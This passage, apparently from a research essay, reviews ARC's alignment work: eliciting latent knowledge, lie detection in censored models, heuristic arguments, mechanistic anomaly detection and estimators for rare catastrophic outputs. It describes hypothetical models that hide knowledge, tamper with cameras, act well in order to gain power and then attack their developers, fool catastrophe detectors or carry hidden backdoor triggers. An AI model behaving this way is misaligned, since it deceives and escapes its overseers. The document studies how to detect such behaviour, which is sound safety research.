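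Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that already concealed information, instead of planting secrets in them. Some Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false statements about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. Casademunt and colleagues selected 90 questions on 12 topics and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain. Several techniques made two models from the Qwen family more truthful, including training them to be honest about unrelated subjects, but none eliminated the false answers. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false identified false answers almost as well as asking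 an uncensored model.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a sharper measurement. The method shows a model a question with the possible answers and, without needing labeled examples, reads from the activations which one the model recognizes as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy, which gives each class of answer equal weight, was 70 to 87 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, and accuracy was 28 to 40 percent on questions that a model didn't know. The method can also distinguish whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it, because the signal stayed strong when a model hid an answer but fell to the level of an unknown question when further training had removed the knowledge.

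In all these experiments, the experimenter has to know the right answers to score a method, but ARC's problem is hardest where nobody knows them. If informed people can answer a test question, a human simulator, which reports what they believe, will score as well as a direct translator, which reports what the model has worked out, so a good score can't show which of the two a method resembles.

The same ambiguity affects the existing method most similar to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and Chua (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles recovered facts that a model had learned in further training and that did not appear in its input text. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles make things up and give vague answers, and that nobody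 can verify whether they describe the activations faithfully. An oracle can also score well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text, much as the human simulator answers from the video.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgments from weaker and stronger forms of oversight, each marked with its quality, and then asks for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. Entrants in the prize contest had proposed something similar. ARC replied that the simplest way to do well in training is to model how the judgments at each level come about. Such a model has no reliable basis for answering when asked for a level that could never have occurred in its training data. The method could still work in practice, but an experiment would need to test this case.

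Experimenters have aimed at an easier standard than ARC's. They test whether a method works on particular existing models, and none of them claims a method that works however a network reasons. Their results are encouraging for developers who want to catch present models hiding something, but they are weaker evidence about future models. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on a test model that reveals its knowledge after a little prompting is little evidence that a method will work on more capable models.

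### How the problem stands

Unlike MIRI's theorems, ELK has become a standard reference in experiments on language models. But the experimenters mainly adopted ARC's question. They took their tools largely from machine learning and based few of their tests on the counterexamples that ARC and the contest entrants worked out.

The worst-case problem remains open. Nobody has published a strategy known to survive every counterexample or shown that such a strategy is impossible, so Christiano's even odds on a solution are unresolved. His forecast of a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year is hard to score because he did not specify what would count. In 2026 Anthropic still listed ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, where researchers can measure progress with public benchmarks.

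ARC changed its approach but kept the goal. According to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, ARC considers its current work on explaining neural networks the most promising way to pursue the agenda in the 2021 report. Its first step in that direction was mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that arise in an unusual way inside the network, so it does not depend on a reporter's answers.

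## Heuristic arguments, ARC's attempt to explain neural networks formally

To notice that an output arose in an unusual way, a program needs an account of how such outputs usually arise. ARC doubted that either existing kind of account would work for large networks. Interpretability researchers look for an explanation that people can understand, but a network may not have one. Formal verification looks for a proof that a computer can check, but even simple facts about very small networks may be too hard to prove. In November 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed looking for something in between. A computer could check these "heuristic arguments", but each would give a best guess that later arguments could revise.

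### Counting twin primes

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians can use a short argument to predict how common they are.

A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. To count twin primes, you need the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, which nobody knows how to calculate exactly. You can estimate it with the presumption of independence, which means multiplying the probabilities of two events when you know nothing about how they are related. Here that gives 1/(ln x)², or about 1 in 191 near a million.

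Multiplying this by a million gives about 5,200 pairs. The figure is too low, partly because primes are more common among smaller numbers. Adding up 1/(ln x)² over every x below a million gives about 6,250.

The two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The true probability is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Together the two corrections multiply the estimate by 1.5, and similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes reduce that factor to about 1.32. The new estimate is about 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

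An estimate like this can be wrong by chance, as when 100 coin tosses give 55 heads, or because someone overlooked a relationship. For example, the naive argument predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only errors due to chance.

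ARC's examples include one where a heuristic count succeeds and one where it fails. In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The heuristic count predicts that such sums exist but are very rare, and in 1988 a mathematician found one. The same kind of count also predicts that two cubes sometimes add up to a cube, which Fermat's last theorem rules out. The count leaves out a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution arises from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. A reasoner who learns this has to lower the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

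Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because they had no formal test for a good argument and were judging their own work.

### What a formal estimator would have to do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. ARC wanted a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It would not have to find the arguments itself. It should return about 6,250 when given only the naive argument about twin primes, and about 8,250 when also given the argument about small primes.

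MIRI's logical inductors would give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes only after many such arguments had led to accurate predictions. The argument alone would not be enough to change their probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Its estimates add up, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y.
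3. It respects proofs. If an argument proves that a quantity cannot be negative, the estimate is not negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change its estimates either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of X times Y is the product of the two separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. They could state the fourth and sixth only informally, because they had no definition of an irrelevant argument or of a reason to think two quantities are related.

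The list does not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the first guess was closer. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can push the estimate much further from the truth. Letting two opponents take turns revealing facts doesn't solve this, since the facts on one side may each move the estimate further than the facts on the other. This is a concern for ARC because its plan relies on an automated search to supply the arguments.

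### Carrying a mean and a variance through a computation

The properties conflict in covariance propagation, an estimator that Christiano and colleagues built for simple computations. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high at the same time and zero if they are independent.

An example computation takes two independent random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It adds the inputs to get a = z₁ + z₂, adds 1 to the second input to get b = 1 + z₂, and multiplies the results to get c = a × b.

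1. The mean of a is 0 and its variance is 2. The mean of b is 1 and its variance is 1.
2. Both a and b contain z₂, so their covariance is 1.
3. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. For c this gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.
4. The variance of c follows from a longer formula that assumes that a and b are jointly normal, so that their means, variances and covariance describe them completely. Its terms here are 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5.

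A method that ignored the covariance would put the mean of c at 0. Covariance propagation gives the exact mean and variance because a and b are jointly normal. But c is not normal, so the next step can go wrong. If the computation multiplies c by b again, the rules give a mean of 2, which is correct, and a variance of 14, although the true variance is 40. Repeated multiplication produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, and the rules cannot record this.

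Tracking every covariance also takes a lot of computation, because a network with a million internal values has about 500 billion pairs of them. Christiano and colleagues therefore track only the pairs listed in a heuristic argument and set all other covariances to zero.

This shortcut can violate the third property. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the covariance of X and Z hasn't been tracked, the shortcut treats it as 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, although a square is never negative.

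Replacing the −1.2 with 0 would discard information the estimator already has, and a simple version of this fix would also mean that the estimate of a sum no longer always equals the sum of the estimates. A better guess in this example is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the average 0.42. The same problem arises for relationships among many quantities at once, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no guess for that case that was both coherent and quick to compute. In 2022 they called finding a better algorithm their current priority in this line of research.

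### Two uses for an explanation

Running a network on a thousand random inputs also gives an estimate of its behavior, often a more reliable one than a heuristic argument gives. ARC wanted heuristic arguments for two tasks for which sampling works poorly.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would apply to cases like the vault in the ELK report. Developers collect many cases in which they are sure the diamond stayed in place and the cameras showed it, and they find an argument that explains why the network predicts a picture of a diamond in these cases. When the AI proposes a new plan, a program checks whether the same argument explains the prediction. If a thief would hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera under that plan, the network predicts a diamond for a different reason, and the program raises an alarm. Sampling cannot detect this difference because it shows only that the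 cameras usually display a diamond, without explaining why they do.

The other job is to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, and its developers can run only 10,000 tests. They have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A heuristic argument might show that the failure requires three conditions, each of which holds for 1 percent of inputs. If nothing suggests that the conditions are related, the estimate is one in a million. The developers could then train the model to lower this estimate without having seen the failure.

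In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at ARC tried this on small language models. They chose words that a model would almost never produce next on a given kind of random input, and compared several ways of estimating how often those words would appear. They measured the true frequencies from far more samples than any of the methods could use.

Some of the methods relied on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. The program looks for inputs that make the rare word more likely and samples them more often than they would normally occur. It then corrects for the bias, so that if it samples an input at 1,000 times the normal rate, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success.

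The others relied on activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's theory. These methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations just before the output, and estimate how often similar activations would produce the rare word. One version splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so a thousand real runs give a million combinations, some of which may produce a word that never appeared in the real runs.

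In ARC's first test of the presumption of independence on language models, both approaches did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, the established technique, did better than activation extrapolation. Importance sampling still has to find inputs that lead to the rare output, which may be impossible if a model produces that output only in response to a signal nobody can guess. ARC therefore went on looking for methods that do not depend on such a search.

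### Later theory

ARC also continued to ask what a good estimator would look like. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argued that it should not be able to predict its own errors. One example in the paper is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before anyone calculates these digits, each could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the actual sum, 78.

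If the estimator's estimate is 90 before it is given any proofs, its prediction of its estimate after the first proof should also be 90. If it predicted 92, there would already be a reason to raise the current estimate to 92. A second condition is that its error on one quantity should be unrelated to its estimates of other quantities, because otherwise it could use those estimates to correct the error.

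An estimator could satisfy these conditions trivially by treating questions about its own answers as a special case and returning whatever the rule requires. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test, which requires the estimator's errors to average out over a known collection of problems. They then showed that for one basic task, estimating the average product of several jointly normal quantities, an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard to compute, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. They could compute approximately accurate estimates under certain assumptions and left the general case open. Two years after the first paper, ARC had a clearer idea of the estimator it was looking for, but that estimator was still hypothetical.

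A separate 2024 result by Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues bears on anomaly detection. In their game, an attacker changes how a function behaves on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender receives the altered function and an input, and must judge whether the input is the trigger. If the defender can efficiently learn a given kind of function from examples, an efficient defense also exists for that kind. For some kinds, such as decision trees of moderate size, defense is easier than learning. But if certain cryptographic methods of scrambling a program are secure, no efficient defense exists for general programs, so no efficient method can find hidden triggers in every finished program. ARC plans to build its explanation of a network during training, when more information is available than the final weights.

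ARC's wider hope rests on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The principle is too vague to prove or refute, but in early 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman published a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of bits into strings of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs. A reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

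With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random circuit would turn each of them into an output ending in ten zeros with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so one would expect about 1,024 such cases. Having none would be an astonishing coincidence, and a circuit with property P therefore almost certainly has some structure that causes it. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V, which takes a circuit and a reasonably short argument, such that:

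- for every circuit with property P, there is an argument that V accepts;
- for at least 99 percent of random circuits, V accepts no argument at all.

The argument serves as the explanation. It need not be a proof, since V may be wrong about some circuits. Proving the conjecture would not show how to find the arguments, but refuting it would undermine the principle behind ARC's program.

Later in 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed replacing the conjecture's random circuits with random neural networks. For this to work, an untrained network should give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, so that a striking pattern would need an explanation. They showed that very wide networks behave this way exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve of inputs. Some common functions qualify only after a small shift. Researchers outside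 ARC have used the conjecture here, but their result gives it a better setting without proving or disproving it.

### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of the plan. He published his reasons in 2025, with ARC's support.

Matolcsi doubted that short explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture is a fairly simple statement about square grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone had missed its explanation. Mathematicians have also long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating a formal language for them, so creating one would be a revolution in mathematics. By the time Matolcsi left,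 ARC had set this goal aside in favor of work closer to neural networks.

An ARC researcher replied that the program could be worthwhile without succeeding completely. The researcher said a theory developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, much as fully understanding how a network works would be. The researcher largely agreed that the goal was daunting and said ARC's priority was to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

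Matolcsi worried most about how to decide which facts need explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and studying its weights will not yield a deeper reason. A search for explanations has limited compute and should not use it looking for one. If the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, the search should not have to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity either. But if the search can accept some facts without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever it is asked to", and so miss deception. Matolcsi knew of no rule for deciding which facts the search should explain.

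The ARC researcher at first thought this question could mostly wait, but after discussing it with colleagues conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026 ARC answered more boldly that it intends to explain everything that happens inside a computation, using a single explanation about as large as the network itself. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and the method should use the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model. This gives a principle for deciding what may go unexplained, but it makes the task larger, and ARC acknowledged that it moves the difficulty to an earlier step. The part about outside data remained untested.

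Matolcsi expected anomaly detection to raise constant false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. If nothing like this happened in the reference cases, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the program raises an alarm even though the AI did its job. A looser definition of "the usual reason" could miss real attacks, because a model that behaves well to gain power later, and then attacks its developers to gain power, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

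ARC's researchers agreed that new situations could cause false alarms, though they expected fewer than he did. Their proposed remedy is to look for the contradictions that half-finished tampering leaves. If an AI has honestly protected the diamond and you remove half of its actions from the plan, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will all agree. If it has tampered with two cameras and you remove the action that altered one of them, the cameras will disagree.

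Matolcsi thought this method was clever but saw no close connection to heuristic arguments. The method also fails if a robber, rather than the AI, attacks the cameras. The AI might defend both the cameras and what they monitor, and removing half of its actions would leave one of them exposed, so an honest AI would look as if it had tampered with the cameras. ARC acknowledged this gap and had no solution.

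Rare outputs raise a similar difficulty. A model might fail only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 messages, the presumption of independence puts the chance of all three at 8 in a trillion. But unkind messages may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation depends on the people who write them, so analyzing the model may not reveal it. ARC replied that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows" about such relationships. Matolcsi tried for a year to work out what "knows" meant in that reply, but never did.

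He also cited Christiano's old example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Any collection of test inputs that developers can describe in advance will almost certainly not contain those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. ARC accepted this too and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but had not proposed any.

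Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. He still thought the research might produce some useful technique. He also warned that he had never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Xu, who had the most complete picture of the plan. Soon after joining, he had volunteered to write the plan up for outsiders, but he kept putting it off because he could not describe it in a way that sounded right to the two of them. His difficulty is a reason for caution about his objections. It also suggests that new researchers could not easily take over the conceptual work, even after more than a year at ARC.

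Some of Matolcsi's doubts could be tested fairly quickly. In his last months at ARC, the team was trying to explain small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, a task that involves no facts about the outside world. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several such networks trained on different tasks.

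## ARC's turn to beating random sampling

When Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC's researchers could estimate some of a network's behavior from its weights, but they had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. Later that year they chose random sampling as the standard. This is the usual way to find out how often a network does something, by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's new goal was to make estimates from the weights that were at least as accurate, using the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls that year's progress the fastest its author had seen since 2022 and credits most of it to the new goal.

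Beating random sampling is one part of a plan for safety training. Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that make a catastrophe likely, and train the model until a catastrophe is unlikely even on those inputs. However, a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare. Beating sampling would solve only the second problem, and ARC hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would solve the first.

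Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when an output meets three conditions, each of which is met one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent can estimate the three chances separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

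Real networks have far more complicated structure than this, so ARC wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to produce the estimate from the explanation of a network.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls the belief behind this program the matching sampling principle (MSP). In its first version, every type of network has an estimator, and every network of that type has an explanation not much longer than its list of weights. Given the explanation, the estimator must meet three conditions for any number of samples N:

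1. Running time: it takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on N inputs.
2. Error: its squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is the squared error to expect from N random samples.
3. Method: it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

If a network outputs 0 or 1 equally often, for example, the variance is 0.25. With 10,000 samples the permitted squared error is 0.000025, so the estimate would typically be within about 0.005 of the truth.

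ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives a working rule, which is never to assume that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. He illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. If you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling puts the average score for the whole range at 40/1,000, or 0.04.

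A mechanistic estimator might start from the assumption that both scores are equally common and that the scores are independent of one another. After checking 1,000 numbers, it still estimates that the rest average zero, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. If the assumption is right, the surplus of 40 was luck, and this estimate is much closer to the truth. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate could be far off, but ARC claims that there would then be an argument showing why, which someone could give to the estimator as part of the explanation.

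The MSP rests on the same idea as ARC's no-coincidence principle. ARC imagines a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an expected average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling could detect with about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because different parts of the circuit use the same input. For example, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, and so is "B and C", so a naive estimate gives a 1/16 chance that both are true. The actual chance is 1/8, because both depend on B. An explanation can account for such overlaps.

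Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the bits and be 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations, with no deeper reason for that number. Once the explanation has identified the ten bits, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average. If it has time for only 512 runs, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC's principle is therefore to match sampling rather than beat it. ARC expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

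The first version has a loophole because the explanation could contain the right answer, which the estimator could then print. To close it, ARC gives the network a second input, a "context", and asks for the average output in a context chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

For a network that plays chess, the context could be the starting position. The network's overall win rate is a single number that fits into any explanation. A list of its win rates from every possible position would be far longer than the network, so a short explanation has to describe how the network plays. The error condition applies to the average over random contexts. No estimator could meet it in every context, because a context might be an arbitrary program that the explanation has no information about.

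An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. Another version of the principle therefore adds a program that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, without taking much longer than the training. If the two took equally long, training and explaining a model would take twice as much compute as training alone. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

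### Random half-spaces

ARC's researchers began with a geometry problem. A flat boundary through the center of a sphere divides space into two half-spaces. Given k randomly chosen half-spaces in n dimensions, they wanted to find the probability that a random point on the sphere lies in all of them. In a plane, two half-spaces whose boundaries cross at right angles share a quarter of all directions, and turning one 30 degrees toward the other increases the share to a third. There is no such simple formula for many half-spaces in many dimensions.

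The algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. It multiplies this by a function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. It does the same for each remaining half-space, then calculates the exact average of the final polynomial. More computing time allows a higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the time needed for 10,000 samples allows degree 2, and the time needed for a million allows degree 3.

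The hard part was matching the speed of sampling, which takes time proportional to N, while standard regression would take time proportional to N² to find the closest polynomial. The researchers solved this by writing the polynomials as combinations of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to calculations with normal distributions. They extended the method to other random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. They had no solution for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

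### Following a distribution through a network

The next problem involved actual neural networks, though untrained ones, whose weights are still random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of deep network. Each layer holds n numbers, where n is the network's width. To produce the next layer, the network forms n weighted sums of these numbers and replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

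The algorithm uses cumulants, numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders capture relationships among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss. For example, suppose two coins are tossed, each is scored as 1 or −1, and a third quantity is the product of the two scores. Any two of these quantities are independent, so all the covariances are zero, yet any two determine the third. Their joint third-order cumulant is 1, while for three independent quantities it would be 0. A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

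The researcher first decides on the highest order to track, K. Cumulant propagation then works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the first layer's weighted sums from the weights, using exact rules.
3. Estimate how ReLU changes these cumulants, using polynomials that approximate it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The mean of the final output is the estimate.

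Suppose two weighted sums are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.1. ReLU raises each mean to 0.40 and lowers each variance to 0.34. The simplest approximation of the new covariance is a quarter of the old one, or 0.025, while the true value is 0.0258. If a sum in the next layer is 0.5 times the first result minus 0.3 times the second, its mean is 0.08 and its variance is about 0.11. The algorithm computes these values without running the network on any input.

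The same shortcut fails for variances. A variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so the shortcut would give a quarter of 1, or 0.25, instead of 0.34. Covariances between different sums are typically about 1/√n, so in a wide network they are small and the shortcut's error hardly matters. The error in the variances stays the same however wide the network is.

Wu and colleagues therefore use a more accurate calculation for variances and for all other cumulants in which the same quantity appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes part of the next order. With both adjustments, the squared error for width n shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, so at K = 3, doubling the width divides it by eight. When they removed the adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

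ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that its basic method, cumulant propagation, first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It says ARC found the decisive details entirely because it decided to try to outperform sampling. In 2022 the method had no accuracy target, so its growing disadvantage in wide networks did not count as a failure. The new goal established how small the error had to be, and theoretical analysis of the error led directly to both adjustments.

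If this account is right, ARC had lacked a precise question more than it lacked ideas. But the account is the researchers' own, and the people had also changed. Christiano is the only author the 2022 and 2026 papers share. The new goal also made the work easier to divide. Winer thinks ARC could ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and others to work on the systems they know best.

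Wu and colleagues build on several papers that track means and covariances through a network. In one from 2022, Fischer and colleagues used the technique to train small image classifiers. ARC extended the method to higher-order statistics and proved that its accuracy improves with width.

### How much faster it is

Running one input through a layer of width n takes about n² multiplications, so sampling N inputs takes about N × n². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves a similar error in about N × n operations, which makes it faster by a factor of n. Without its compressed way of storing the higher cumulants, the algorithm would only match the speed of sampling.

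The theorem ignores constant factors and applies to very wide, fixed-depth networks that use a polynomial in place of ReLU. It holds only at high accuracy, roughly what random sampling achieves with n² samples or more. Wu and colleagues expect they can extend the proof, but for now the evidence about ReLU comes from experiments.

The researchers tested networks up to 256 wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers (those between input and output), their best algorithms were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, they were usually 10 to 100 times more efficient, and sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the operations that sampling did. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Its errors build up from layer to layer, while sampling error does not depend on depth. The method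 also does badly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, though it is still faster for networks with two hidden layers. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the researchers programmed inefficiently. Their operation counts also leave out redundant calculations that the current program performs and a better one would avoid. They expect more programming work to close most of the gap, but haven't done it.

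Rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. The algorithm's typical error was below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695 (about one in 570,000). It was more accurate than the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. For events rarer than that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

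This is a clear improvement on ARC's 2024 experiments with language models, where the methods closest to its theory did worse than importance sampling. But the 2026 test didn't include importance sampling, so it's unclear whether ARC's method would now do better. The networks in the 2026 test are also much simpler than a language model.

The estimates can also guide training. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them. This method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the guarantees hold only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

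### Networks that have learned something

Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would leave those out. ARC compares its position to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are the first case, and the step from each case to the next is a method that updates the explanation after every small change in training, so that the estimator can track the high-order cumulants that have become important. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

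In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on an intermediate case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the weights after that layer. In this case, the explanation supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC still had only a partial solution to the problem of summing an infinite series built from those coefficients quickly enough.

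ARC still has far to go, even with very small fully trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a public collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC defines "explaining" a network as estimating its accuracy mechanistically at least as well as sampling does.

The simplest model in ARC's case study has ten weights and handles lists of two numbers. For some inputs, its answer depends on comparing the two numbers after multiplying each by a coefficient. The coefficients should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The deduction took a few calculations, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

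ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It adds up how unlikely each fact used in an explanation would be by chance, then adds whatever surprise the explanation leaves. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that went into training. For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits, which is the surprise of 40 coin tosses all landing heads. ARC considers this a plausible figure for the amount of selection in that network's training.

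ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has failed to understand one with 432 weights that does the same for ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They also built a network by hand that finds the largest number remaining when each entry in turn is left out. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number in the full list. This network is 99 percent accurate, but it doesn't explain the trained one, whose other 11 units are too densely connected to match up with it.

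ARC would regard an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, and it has invited others to try. A reader of *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The reader's code is private, and the result is reportedly identical to a sampled figure. Sampled figures normally contain some random error, so both numbers may have come from the same set of inputs. If so, the calculation would not be the kind of prediction ARC asked for. ARC said in that discussion that it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its satisfaction.

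ARC has not produced the single method for several small networks that Matolcsi hoped to see. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag." ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the weights, but it hasn't worked out the details.

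Winer also reports that ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now. He cannot say how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Without it or a substitute, the training plan has no way to deal with a model that fools its catastrophe detector. ARC has also spent little time on inputs from the real world, but Winer thinks the problem has become a set of well-defined technical questions in recent months.

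### A contest to improve the estimates

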